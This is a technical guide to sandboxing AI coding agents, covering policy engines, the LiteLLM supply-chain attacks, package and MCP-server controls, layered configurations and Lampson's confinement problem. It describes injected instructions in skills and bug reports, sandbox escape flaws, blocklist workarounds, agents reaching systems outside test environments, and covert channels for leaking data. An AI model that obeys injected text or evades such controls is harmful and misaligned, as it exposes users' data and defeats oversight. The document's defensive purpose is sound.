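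Strands Box applies these rules on a developer's own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it is an open-source sandbox from AWS, currently a developer preview for Macs with Apple's own processors. It confines the agent with Seatbelt and leaves it four ways to act, each of which consults the policy engine:

- a shell interpreter, which runs its commands;
- a Python interpreter;
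- a broker for MCP servers;
- a gateway for network traffic.

All four write to one shared history, so a rule can connect events from different tools. For instance, it can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, whether a shell command or a Python script read it. BPFence enforces similar rules on system calls, but Strands Box rules can also refer to tool calls. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, suggests allowing `git push`, which uploads code, only after the tests have passed.

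The design combines two kinds of control that a harness usually keeps separate. Seatbelt prevents the agent from bypassing the checkpoints, and the policy engine evaluates actions that Seatbelt can't interpret.

### Three Slack posts in ten minutes

In AWS's demonstration of Strands Box, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post to Slack, a workplace messaging service, three times in ten minutes. AWS documents a rule of the same shape for AgentCore, with a different tool and a five-minute window. Adapted to Slack, it consists of one rule that permits posting and another that forbids a post at time t if

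number of post requests between t − 10 minutes and t > 3

The count includes the post that the engine is currently judging. Suppose the agent tries to post five times:

| Time | Requests counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1 | Allowed |
| 10:02 | 2 | Allowed |
| 10:05 | 3 | Allowed |
| 10:07 | 4 | Refused |
| 10:11 | 3 | Allowed |

Strands Box returns an error for the fourth post that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it should wait. By 10:11 the first post is more than ten minutes old. Under AgentCore's definitions, the engine records the refused post as an error, not a request, so it doesn't count against the allowance.

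A spending cap would fail if it counted responses instead of requests, because agents often make several calls at once and none has a response until the service replies. InfoQ reports AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, the total is zero at each check and all three transfers go through. If it adds up requests, the total reaches $6,000 at the third transfer, which is blocked.

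The documented rule for single-use approvals may have the same weakness, since it checks whether a transfer has *completed* since the approval. Two transfers requested together could both pass. A payment service can prevent this by numbering each approval and accepting each number only once.

In AgentCore, the history covers one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. A caller can therefore reset the count by starting a new session, and AWS warns that the limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Software that the agent can't influence should assign the identifier. If the limit matters, the service that receives the calls should enforce it too.

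AWS also limits each condition in AgentCore to a 24-hour window. A daily spending cap just fits, but a rule that bans outside contact once the agent has read confidential data would lapse after a day, even if the data were still in the model's context. Ending the session before the window closes would avoid this.

### The cost of a larger trusted computing base

Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box has more code to trust than simpler sandboxes, including interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols. "More code means more opportunity for bugs," he writes, and a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of malformed inputs.

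Anderson sets three requirements for an enforcement point. The design does well on checking every action and worse on being small enough to verify. Anthropic's failed proxy supports the concern about verification. But a bug in a checkpoint doesn't necessarily disable Seatbelt, so the agent might escape the policy and still be unable to open the SSH key. Developers should therefore set the sandbox's limits as tightly as they would without the policy engine.

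Help Net Security notes that if a developer grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access and the policy engine doesn't record it. A rule that blocks web requests after the agent reads customer data would therefore never take effect if the agent had direct access to the customer files. The developer should leave such files off the direct list so that the agent has to read them through an interpreter.

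Rules that depend on past events are also harder to verify. Cedar comes with tools that can prove properties of a set of rules, for example that no combination of them permits a certain action. According to InfoQ, AWS created Dogwood as a separate language because its conditions on past events don't support that analysis. AWS also says that the reference interpreter it released is for testing, not production. A production version needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, because the rules depend on an accurate record of past events.

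AWS has since tried to make rules easier to write. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, in preview in December 2026, that uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures and tool-call logs. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to check for conflicting rules and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach, and shows which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. Approved policies go to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box. Given Dogwood's limits at release, customers should ask whether this analysis covers rules about past events.

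Greenlight can also propose rule changes based on the agent's recent activity. A rule drafted this way will tend to permit whatever the agent already does, including anything unnecessary that nobody noticed. Reviewers should compare the draft with what the task requires.

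## Installing packages, skills and tool servers

An agent that installs software puts code on the computer that neither it nor the developer has read. A permission rule can make the harness ask for approval first, but the request shows a package's name and perhaps its version, which reveal little about what the code does.

### What an installation does

Suppose the example agent needs a library for handling dates (action 5). It runs `npm install`, the usual command for adding JavaScript packages to a project:

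1. npm asks the registry, a public server that stores packages, which versions exist, and picks one that the project's settings allow.
2. It does the same for every package that the library depends on, and for their dependencies in turn.
3. It downloads all of them and unpacks them into `node_modules`, a directory in the workspace.
4. If a package includes an install script, npm may run it at once, under the developer's account.
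5. Later, the test runner, the editor or the developer's own program loads the installed files and runs the code in them.

An installation therefore needs network access, many file writes and new processes together, and it leaves code behind. That code gets the permissions of whatever runs it. If C is the set of all programs that ever load a package, and perm(c) contains the permissions of program c, the package can use

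⋃ perm(c), over all c in C

A sandbox around the install command limits only the code that runs during installation. Installed code can also run later, with the permissions of the process that loads it. A sandboxed test runner gives it little additional access, but a developer who starts the project from an ordinary terminal lets it do everything their account can do.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

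LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs call models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), Python's main public package registry. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the likely source as Trivy, a previously compromised security scanner used in the project's build system.

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, raised the alarm. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the engineer's session with Claude Code and gives the times in UTC:

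- **10:52** The attackers uploaded version 1.82.8.
- **10:58** Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, started one of FutureSearch's own MCP servers on the engineer's laptop. The launcher downloaded 77 packages that the server needed, including the six-minute-old LiteLLM.
- **11:09** The engineer forced a restart because about 11,000 processes had overwhelmed the laptop.
- **11:40** The engineer and Claude Code found the malicious file.
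- **11:58** The engineer downloaded a fresh copy inside a container to confirm the finding, and emailed PyPI.

Nobody had asked to install LiteLLM that morning. The engineer's own project was safe because it pinned LiteLLM to an older version, but that pin did not apply to the MCP server. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files and shell history, encrypted them and sent them to an outside server. A bug in the malware caused the flood of processes, and without that bug the laptop would probably have shown no sign of trouble.

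Claude Code at first attributed the processes to a runaway loop in its own tools, because harnesses also pass encoded scripts to Python. Malware can hide among an agent's normal activity, which also defeats monitors that rely on a fixed definition of normal behaviour.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry, and its figure fits the engineer's timeline. The shorter figures can't be right, because in that timeline the package was still available 66 minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8. Many of the downloads probably came from automated builds, so the number of affected people is unknown. In August,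 the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

PyPI also warns that attackers use publishing tokens stolen from developers to compromise more packages. An agent on a package maintainer's laptop can therefore put that maintainer's users at risk too.

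### What each control assumes

A *private registry* is a server that an organisation's computers install packages from instead of the public registry. Staff decide which packages it contains. This works well against the most common kind of malicious package, which PyPI describes as a new project, often with a name that resembles a popular one. It also helps when a model invents a package name or gets one slightly wrong. But LiteLLM was an established package that many organisations would have approved. Staff have to approve versions as well as names, because a registry that copies every new release automatically would have copied LiteLLM's malicious releases.

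Developers can instead fix, or *pin*, the version they install. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) allowed the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack took the latest release. PyPI recommends a *lock file*, which records the exact version of every package and a checksum, a short value computed from the package's contents. If somebody replaces the contents under the same version number, the checksum no longer matches. A lock file protects only if the recorded version was clean, and an agent that updates dependencies rewrites the file, so the developer should review changes to it.

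With a *waiting period*, the package manager ignores any release younger than a chosen age. If a registry removes a malicious release after a time q, a waiting period w protects everyone who uses it when

w ≥ q

PyPI's example of a waiting period for new releases is three days. Even one day would have been enough in the LiteLLM attack, where the malicious releases were available for about two and a half hours, and in a related attack on the package telnyx, where they were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI advises developers to set the waiting period for the whole machine, so that it applies every time they run the Python package managers pip or uv. A machine-wide setting would probably have covered the MCP server's launcher, which a project's own lock file did not.

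Waiting to install new releases works only if somebody else finds the malware in time. If everyone waited, fewer victims would notice it, though PyPI also relies on researchers who scan new packages. Waiting also delays security fixes, though PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to developers, skip the wait for security updates by default.

Switching off install scripts, which npm allows, stops a package from running code during installation, but it also breaks packages that need to compile part of themselves. PyPI reported that the LiteLLM malware ran on install, but FutureSearch found that version 1.82.8 used a startup file that Python runs whenever it starts. A different attack in May 2026 hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. According to LiteLLM, the malware in the affected Mistral library ran when a program imported the library. Install scripts are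 worth switching off, but the harmful code in the LiteLLM and Mistral packages did not need one.

A signature can show which release process produced a package. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after March, LiteLLM adopted short-lived publishing credentials, signed its container images and tied its publishing account to one laptop in its office. On 21 October 2026, attackers nevertheless used LiteLLM's release system to build, sign and publish another malicious version, so its signature was valid.

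The October release was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes. Its code also ran whenever Python started, and it searched for credentials, including the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected in March because it pinned its dependencies, but this time the image was malicious too. For about two and a half hours, general labels such as `latest` pointed to the bad image. Pinning an image by its checksum avoids this, because a checksum always refers to the same image.

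| Control | What it assumes | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved package names | An approved package stays safe | No protection | No protection |
| Lock file with checksums | The recorded version was clean | Protects anyone who didn't update during the attack | Same |
| Three-day waiting period | Somebody finds the malware within three days | Protects | Protects, but not for container images |
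| Install scripts off | Harmful code runs only during installation | No protection | No protection |
| Signature check | Attackers don't control the release process | Could have raised suspicion, had LiteLLM signed its releases | No protection |
| Disposable environment without secrets | Nothing valuable enters it, and nothing unsafe leaves it | Little to steal | Little to steal |

A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that the developer deletes after the task. It is the only control in the table that still helps once malicious code is running, and it also simplifies cleanup. On a normal laptop, removing the package is not enough, because the malware may already have copied the keys, so the developer has to replace all of them.

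The package manager's cache has to be disposable too. When the FutureSearch engineer reopened Cursor after the first cleanup, the malicious package ran again. A container that shares the developer's usual cache could reintroduce the same package in the next session.

### Network for setup, none for the work

*Two-phase confinement* gives installation the network access it needs and withdraws that access before the installed code does any work. For the example agent, the phases could have these limits:

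| | Setup | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Downloads from the package registry only | None |
| Reads | Development tools, the dependency list and the lock file | Development tools and the workspace |
| Writes | `node_modules` and a temporary cache | The workspace, except `node_modules` |
| Secrets | None | None |

A malicious install script that runs during setup can send data only to the registry, and it has access to almost no data. Once the work begins, the package's code can read the source but cannot send it anywhere. The registry rule should permit only downloads, because registries also accept uploads.

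Sandlock can make this change within a single sandbox when the test runner starts, and can close off more paths as well as the network. Wang and Zheng point out that `npm install` also needs write access under `node_modules`, which the tests should not keep.

A harness that knows which command is the installation can do this more simply, with one sandbox for setup and another for work. It should end every setup process before the work phase starts. Otherwise, a background process started by an install script could keep a connection open and steal data later.

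OpenAI's hosted version of Codex, which runs in the company's containers, launched in 2025 with a similar sequence. A setup script could install dependencies over the internet, and the agent then worked offline. The setup script also had access to secrets, which OpenAI removed before the agent started. This keeps the secrets from the agent but not from the packages, whose install scripts run during setup. If the setup needs a password for a private registry, a proxy outside the container can add it to the download requests.

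If the FutureSearch MCP server had run under such limits, the malware would have found no keys during setup and had no connection during the work. But the package would still have been on the disk, and it would have run with the engineer's permissions if the engineer later started the server outside the sandbox. New dependencies should stay in the sandbox at least until the waiting period has passed.

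The arrangement is awkward when an agent discovers mid-task that it needs another package. The harness can hide the source code again, return to the setup phase and install the package there. Action 5 then succeeds without making the source code and a network connection available in the same phase. Tests that contact outside services are harder to support, because the developer has to allow each service individually or replace it with a local imitation.

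### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

People also install extensions to the agent itself. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the harness gives the model when it is relevant to a task. A *plugin* is a package of extensions, which may include skills, hooks and MCP servers.

Anthropic points out that any outside resource may contain malicious code or injected instructions in its text. Pinning versions and reviewing source code address the code but not the text. If a pinned skill contains an instruction to copy configuration files into a public bug report, the model will receive that instruction every time it uses the skill. A skill's instructions are usually short enough to read in full, which is rarely true of a software package and its dependencies. Developers should read a skill before installing it and again whenever it changes.

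Extensions also last longer than a malicious web page. Anthropic warns that an instruction hidden in a file that persists between sessions, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`, re-enters the model's context each time the agent starts.

NVIDIA's red team notes that the settings for a local MCP server contain the shell command that starts it. Permission to add a server is therefore permission to run a program, often outside the sandbox. In April 2026, OX Security published an advisory on this behaviour in Anthropic's MCP development kit, which runs any command it receives. LiteLLM, which lets users add MCP servers, responded by restricting that function to administrators. A coding agent on a laptop needs an equivalent limit, so the settings that list its servers should be read-only.

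A remote tool can change at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic argues that a locally installed tool is easier to trust than a remote one because the user can read its code, pin its version and know that it will not change. This holds only if the user also pins every dependency. The MCP server on the FutureSearch laptop was local, but it still fetched new code when the editor started it.

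A remote server runs no code on the laptop and receives only what the agent sends it. Anthropic recommends trying remote tools with fake data first if they aren't in its reviewed directory. This may reveal a tool that is malicious from the start, but not one that becomes malicious later, so the agent should also have no access to data that the tool doesn't need.

For local tools, NVIDIA's red team recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts, including hooks, skills and the scripts that launch MCP servers. It also suggests running them under their own user account where possible. This covers processes that a sandbox for shell commands misses, but it is harder to set up because an editor needs more access than any one command. Wang and Zheng suggest a narrower approach, in which an MCP server runs each tool call as a child process with its own limits. But the server's own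 code and dependencies would also need a sandbox, because the malware in LiteLLM would have run in the server before any tool call.

### Settings that arrive with a repository

Cloning a repository can also install instruction files, hooks and settings for an agent. NVIDIA's red team warns that a malicious hook in a repository can affect everyone who clones it.

Claude Code used to read a folder's settings without first asking whether the developer trusted the folder. A developer who cloned a repository only to review a stranger's proposed change could therefore run the stranger's hook without agreeing to anything. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask first, and it advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as suspiciously as a request from the internet.

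The repair makes the user's answer take effect, but the user may have little information to base it on. Someone who has just cloned a repository to review it wants to open it and will probably say yes. The harness could help by listing the commands that the project's settings would run, or by offering to open the folder with hooks and MCP servers switched off. A developer can also review strangers' code in a disposable container.

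An update to the repository may add a hook after the user has trusted the folder, so a harness should ask the user for trust again whenever the project's settings change.

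## What the combined layers stop and what they leave open

No single control can decide all eight test actions, so a developer has to combine several. File rules have no effect on a remote database, for example, and a limited database credential does not stop a malicious install script. NVIDIA's red team offers a useful ranking to start from. It calls three controls mandatory because they stop the most serious attacks that injected instructions can achieve, and it recommends six more.

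### One configuration for the example agent

The table applies all nine controls to the agent that maintains a repository on a developer's laptop. The harness and its tools run in a microVM, and the proxy runs on the host.

| Control | NVIDIA's ranking | Setting for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Required | The proxy is the only route out. It allows the package registry during setup, then the model provider, one GitHub repository and the database tool |
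| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | The microVM holds a copy of the repository and nothing else of the developer's |
| Block writes to the agent's settings and extensions | Required | Settings, hooks, skills and the list of MCP servers are read-only |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | The home directory, including `~/.ssh`, is absent from the microVM |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Tests, MCP servers and project tools run in the microVM, while the editor stays on the laptop |
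| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | The microVM provides one |
| Ask for approval of every exception | Recommended | Each approval covers one action and then expires |
| Keep secrets out of the sandbox | Recommended | The proxy adds the real GitHub token and model key to approved requests |
| Limit the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | The developer deletes the microVM after each task |

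The red team also recommends sending domain-name lookups only to trusted servers, because a lookup can carry data out. Here the proxy does the lookups, so the microVM doesn't need to make any.

NVIDIA's guidance leaves inaccurate model output to the user, so it does not deal with an agent that deletes the wrong database rows by mistake. Four additions cover that case and some others:

- The agent reaches the production database through a tool outside the microVM, whose credential does not include the right to delete.
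- A lock file fixes package versions, and a private registry holds back releases younger than three days. A hijacked agent could change a waiting period set in the package manager, but not one set in the registry.
- A monitor in the microVM sends its records to another machine immediately.
- The agent's work returns to the laptop as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines, and the developer reviews it before applying it.

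A company with many developers also needs an order of precedence for its access rules. NVIDIA proposes four tiers. The first prohibits access to critical files company-wide, and no user can override it. The second lets the agent read and write its workspace without approval, except for configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions, such as reading one SSH key that a task needs. The fourth refuses everything else unless the user approves the individual case. The first and third tiers can conflict, because a company that prohibits all of `~/.ssh` also rules out the exception for one key there. The company can avoid this by listing the forbidden keys individually or writing the exception into its own policy.

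OpenAI uses a less strict configuration for its own staff. It excludes Codex's full-access mode and applies a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The stricter configuration takes more effort, mainly because the developer has to reproduce the project's tools inside the microVM.

### The eight actions under this configuration

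Each row shows which layer decides the action and what the other layers contribute. "Outside service" means the registry, GitHub or the database.

| Action | MicroVM and file rules | Outbound proxy | Permission rules | Outside service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a source file | Decides | – | Allow | – | Allowed |
| 2. Read the SSH key | Decides: the key is absent | – | Refuse | – | Blocked |
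| 3. Edit a source file | Decides | – | Allow | – | Allowed |
| 4. Change a development tool that the editor runs | Decides: the laptop's tools are absent | – | Refuse | – | Blocked |
| 5. Install a package | Limits what its code can read | Decides: downloads only, during setup | Ask the user | Holds back new releases | Allowed during setup |
| 6. Send data to an allowed domain | Limits what data the agent has | Decides: listed requests only | Ask before a comment | Limits the token to one repository | Partly allowed |
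| 7. Load a kernel module | Decides: the agent lacks the privilege | – | – | – | Blocked |
| 8. Delete database rows | – | Blocks direct connections | Refuse | Decides: the credential lacks the right | Blocked |

The monitor has no column because it decides nothing in this configuration, although it records attempts at all eight.

Five of the eight actions depend on the first column, so a mistake there can do a lot of damage. For example, if the developer shares the home directory with the microVM for convenience, the agent's shell commands can read the SSH key and alter the editor's tools, despite the permission rules.

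The table does not show a second safeguard against loading a kernel module. Even if the agent became administrator and loaded one inside the microVM, the laptop's files would still be absent, and the proxy would still check the agent's traffic.

The database result holds only while no task requires deletion. Once the developer gives the agent a credential or tool that can delete rows, the agent can delete them within the limits of that credential or tool.

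### When layers add up

Suppose that one control misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%. People often multiply the two figures:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past the first control is no more likely than any other to get past the second. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

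If the last term is unknown, the two miss rates only show that the combined miss rate is between 0% and 5%. At 5%, every attack that beats the second control also beats the first, so the first adds no protection.

A shared kernel pushes the result upwards. Suppose that 2% of attacks exploit a kernel flaw that disables both controls, and that the controls miss 10% and 5% of the remaining attacks independently. The combined miss rate is

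0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5%

That is five times the naive figure. A third control on the same kernel that also misses 10% would reduce the total only to about 2.05%. The total stays above 2% no matter how many such controls the developer adds.

Alex Zenla, founder of the security company Edera, told LinuxInsider that one critical Linux bug can undermine namespaces, seccomp, AppArmor and eBPF defences together. Edera sells hypervisor-based isolation, so she has a commercial interest in this argument, but she is right about the mechanism because all four depend on the same kernel. Combining them still helps against attacks that don't exploit the kernel, because file rules can restrict access by path, which a system-call filter cannot check.

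Layers can share other points of failure. An approval prompt and a request to run a command outside the sandbox both depend on the same user's attention. A second model that reviews the first model's actions may be vulnerable to the same deceptive text. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox still go through the usual permission rules unless the user chooses auto-allow mode, which can run them without asking. That mode weakens the permission layer to reduce interruptions, which is reasonable only if the sandbox is strict.

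Enforcing layers in different places makes them more independent. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for Claude Cowork's virtual machine, two operate outside the guest kernel, so they would keep working even if an agent gained full control of the guest. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for a similar case. It keeps the user's credentials inside the enforcing virtual machine, so an agent that finds a network route around that machine can expose the data it already has, but not the user's accounts.

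Nobody has good figures for how often real layers fail together. Rashidi's survey found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control designs on a shared benchmark. Multiplying vendors' published miss rates would therefore give a number that looks precise but that little evidence supports.

### A scale for the strength of a layer

The word "sandboxed" can describe anything from a microVM to a proxy setting that programs can ignore. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project from 2026, tries to make sandboxes comparable by scoring the strength of seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The project's scoring text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the score levels.

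| Score | Level | Who or what enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Full access to the user's files |
| 1 | Cooperative | The sandboxed process itself, which can ignore or undo the limit | Proxy settings without any network block |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program, which the operator can reconfigure | A policy engine that checks tool calls |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel, and nobody can loosen the limit during the session | Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt |
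| 4 | Structural | The hardware, or the absence of the resource | A microVM, or a sandbox without a network device |

The scale's most useful distinction is between cooperative and software-enforced limits. Even a sophisticated proxy scores 1 if programs in the sandbox can connect without it. Lists of forbidden shell commands also score 1, because an agent can achieve the same effect with a different command.

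The project also scores existing products. E2B, a cloud sandbox built on microVMs, gets 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because it keeps secrets in environment variables that the agent can read. Claude Code gets 3 for isolation, files and network, and 1 for credentials. Nono gets 3 for credentials. To score a combination, the project takes the highest score at each layer, so Claude Code with Nono scores 3 on every layer except resource limits, which neither product covers.

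That last step is questionable because, if a score of 3 means that the host's kernel enforces the limit, a row of 3s may describe several layers that fail together. Under the taxonomy, a layer that depends on the isolation boundary can't score higher than that boundary, but this rule doesn't distinguish six independent limits from six that share one kernel.

Under the scoring text, any escape hatch, meaning a way to bypass the restrictions, caps a layer at 1. By default, Claude Code can ask the user to rerun a failed command outside its sandbox, so a strict reader would give it 1 until the user disables that option. Level 4 also groups two different kinds of protection, microVMs, whose boundaries can contain flaws, and keeping keys out of the agent's environment, which prevents the agent from reading them whatever flaws it finds.

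In TechRadar's opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder welcomes the scale but places Linux namespaces at 3, while the scoring text places them at 2 unless they are used with a kernel filter. The piece notes that the scores come mostly from documentation rather than tests, and that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. The taxonomy also doesn't measure how quickly a person learns of an anomaly. In the example configuration, the developer should decide in advance who can stop the agent and which keys to replace.

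A high score also doesn't mean that a harmful action is blocked. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as covered when files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Claude Code with Nono meets that threshold. But an agent that is allowed to read source code and post to GitHub can still publish the code, however strongly the kernel enforces the list of allowed hosts. The scale measures how hard a rule is to bypass, so the developer still has to check what the rule permits.

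### Faulty settings and faulty code

A correct setting or patch would remove a fault without preventing the agent from doing its task. An inherent limit would remain even if every component were correctly configured and free of bugs. Public accounts of agent incidents often mix the two, although they require different responses.

Some controls will fail because people make errors in the programs and settings that enforce them. Smith (2026), in *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent*, describes two Codex flaws that let code in a cloned repository run on the host without an approval prompt. One of them affected even the read-only mode. OpenAI has patched both. According to Rashidi, researchers at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, although the vendors already knew about several of the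 flaws in Codex and Claude Code. The contest excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode, so these flaws were reachable through ordinary use.

Each error in enforcement code can be repaired, and old, widely used components tend to have fewer left. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held while its custom proxy failed. Developers should therefore install updates promptly, prefer established components, and keep custom enforcement code small. Faulty code is a practical problem rather than a limit of principle, but it persists for now because new products contain new code.

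Settings are harder to patch because every user writes their own. In one study Rashidi describes, researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, had a language model look for ways around them, and confirmed the workarounds by running them. Depending on the type of workaround, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed. Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. One system in the survey cut the attack success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, but its developers assumed that nobody had compromised the enforcement software.

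GitLab has an option to fail any job whose sandbox does not start, and individual projects cannot override it. However, the option looks for the sandbox program in the job's own environment, and a project that supplies its own container image also supplies that program. GitLab therefore says it cannot guarantee complete isolation in that case. An organisation can close this gap by building the approved images centrally.

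In 2026, several AI laboratories reported that agents had reached systems outside their test environments. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, these incidents prompted laboratories such as OpenAI to re-evaluate the security of their training platforms.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws a lesson for anyone who uses an allowlist. Let D be the allowed services, and let T be those that the agent could take over. The agent's true reach is

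D ∪ ⋃ reach(s), over all s in T

In the case GitLab analyses, the sandbox could contact only a package service, but that service could contact the whole internet. The company recommends four repairs:

- Block the functions that an installation never uses, such as the service's administration pages.
- Let the service contact only the registries it serves.
- Raise an alert when traffic departs from short, routine downloads.
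- Protect any service that an untrusted program can reach as if it faced the internet.

The second repair provides most of the protection, because it shrinks reach(s) even if nobody has found the flaw that would let an agent take over the service. The private registry in the example configuration needs the same limit.

### Rules govern resources, not purposes

Suppose every setting is right and no component has a bug. The developer has given the agent a tool that deletes test orders created before a chosen date. In one session, the developer asks the agent to clean up old test orders. In another, a stranger's bug report contains a hidden instruction to do the same, and the agent follows it.

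Let x(r) be everything that an enforcement point can check about a request r, such as the tool, its arguments, the credential and earlier events. If

x(r₁) = x(r₂)

then the enforcement point must treat r₁ and r₂ alike. The two deletions can match in all these respects and differ only in whose purpose they serve. Any rule that allows the first therefore allows the second.

Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that Airlock does not establish the intent of permitted actions. Logs do not establish it either. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

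A defender can reply that x(r) is not fixed. The developer could issue a separate credential for the cleanup, valid for an hour, or require the user to approve it through a channel the agent can't write to. The stranger's request would then lack the credential or approval, and the database could refuse it. This turns a difference in purpose into a difference that rules can check.

I find no fault in the reply as far as it goes.

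Limiting a credential to a task works when the task's purpose is known before the agent reads anything untrusted. But during the hour the cleanup credential is valid, an injected instruction can use it too, perhaps with a later date than the developer intended. Narrower grants reduce the overlap between legitimate and injected uses, but only a grant that fixes every argument in advance removes it, and that leaves the agent nothing to decide.

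Agents also act outside their task even without an attacker, and Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in his survey addresses this. For actions like deletion, the developer should add a safeguard that works regardless of the action's purpose, such as a backup or a delay before the database permanently removes the rows.

### Permitted steps can combine

The example agent is allowed to read the source code and to comment on a bug report. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let it publish the source code in a comment. A rule that checks each step separately can't prevent this without forbidding one of the steps.

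Listing every bad combination of permitted actions is impractical. An agent with 50 kinds of permitted action has 2,500 possible ordered pairs and 125,000 sequences of three, which is too many for people to review.

The best defense is a rule that depends on the agent's earlier actions, like those that Help Net Security describes in Strands Box. A rule that blocks outgoing requests after a sensitive read covers every sequence that begins with that read, however many steps follow, so nobody has to list the sequences individually. Such rules do require trusting more code.

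Stricter rules can also block the agent's work. Every useful task for this agent begins with reading source code and ends with sending something to GitHub, so a rule that blocks all sending after any reading would stop the agent from proposing a fix. The developer can split the task into stages or have a person approve the final message, but a message that has to describe the code can always include some of it.

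Harmful combinations are more likely when permissions remain valid after the subtask they were issued for. PORTICO, a system in Rashidi's survey, addresses this problem, which its developers call lingering authority, by issuing temporary permissions and withdrawing them when the subtask ends. The example agent would lose the right to comment on report 412 before starting on the next report.

### Files that trusted programs run later

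File rules are meant to stop the agent from altering tools that the developer's editor runs (action 4), but such tools can easily fall inside the boundary. Bolin's example is Prettier, which formats source code. JavaScript projects usually keep their own copy in `node_modules`, which is in the workspace, and many editors run it whenever the developer saves a file. If the agent can write there, its changes run later with the developer's full permissions.

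The general argument has three premises:

1. The agent must be able to write some files, or it is useless.
2. Programs outside the sandbox run some of those files, or obey settings in them.
3. Those programs have permissions that the agent lacks.

Text that the agent writes can take effect with permissions that nobody gave the agent, and a stronger sandbox doesn't change this. According to the taxonomy's scoring text, for example, shutting down a microVM ends every process but leaves behind whatever the agent wrote to a shared project folder.

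In the example configuration, the agent works on a copy of the project and only the patch returns, so a modified formatter in the microVM's `node_modules` never reaches the laptop. The developer can also run the project's formatter and tests inside the sandbox. The remaining risk is the patch itself, which might change a build script, a list of dependencies or the formatter's settings. A review should start with those files, and a tool can flag them automatically because their names are known.

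These measures don't cover the program the agent was asked to write. Somebody will eventually run it outside any sandbox meant for the agent, and its safety will then depend on code review, tests, and how much access it has in production.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the last limit in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how to stop a program from passing its caller's data to anyone else. Besides obvious routes, such as writing to a file that another program can read, he identified two that are harder to close. *Legitimate channels* carry information that the program is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services, in which it could hide data. *Covert channels* are effects not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. A second program could read a message from changes in the load.

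An agent can leak data through legitimate channels, such as a comment on a bug report, and through covert ones. The Airlock paper lists covert channels that remain despite the system's precautions. For example, the agent's virtual machine still hands control to the host when it uses certain device registers, and the agent could encode data in the values or their timing if software on the host cooperated.

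Total isolation would close these channels completely, but it would also prevent the agent from doing anything for its user. Lampson proposed a more practical rule, that the caller should determine what the confined program puts into the channels. For the agent, that means replacing free text with a fixed set of choices.

The gain can be calculated. A channel that offers n distinguishable messages carries at most log₂ n bits each time the agent uses it. If the agent may only attach one of eight labels to a bug report, each label carries at most

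log₂ 8 = 3 bits

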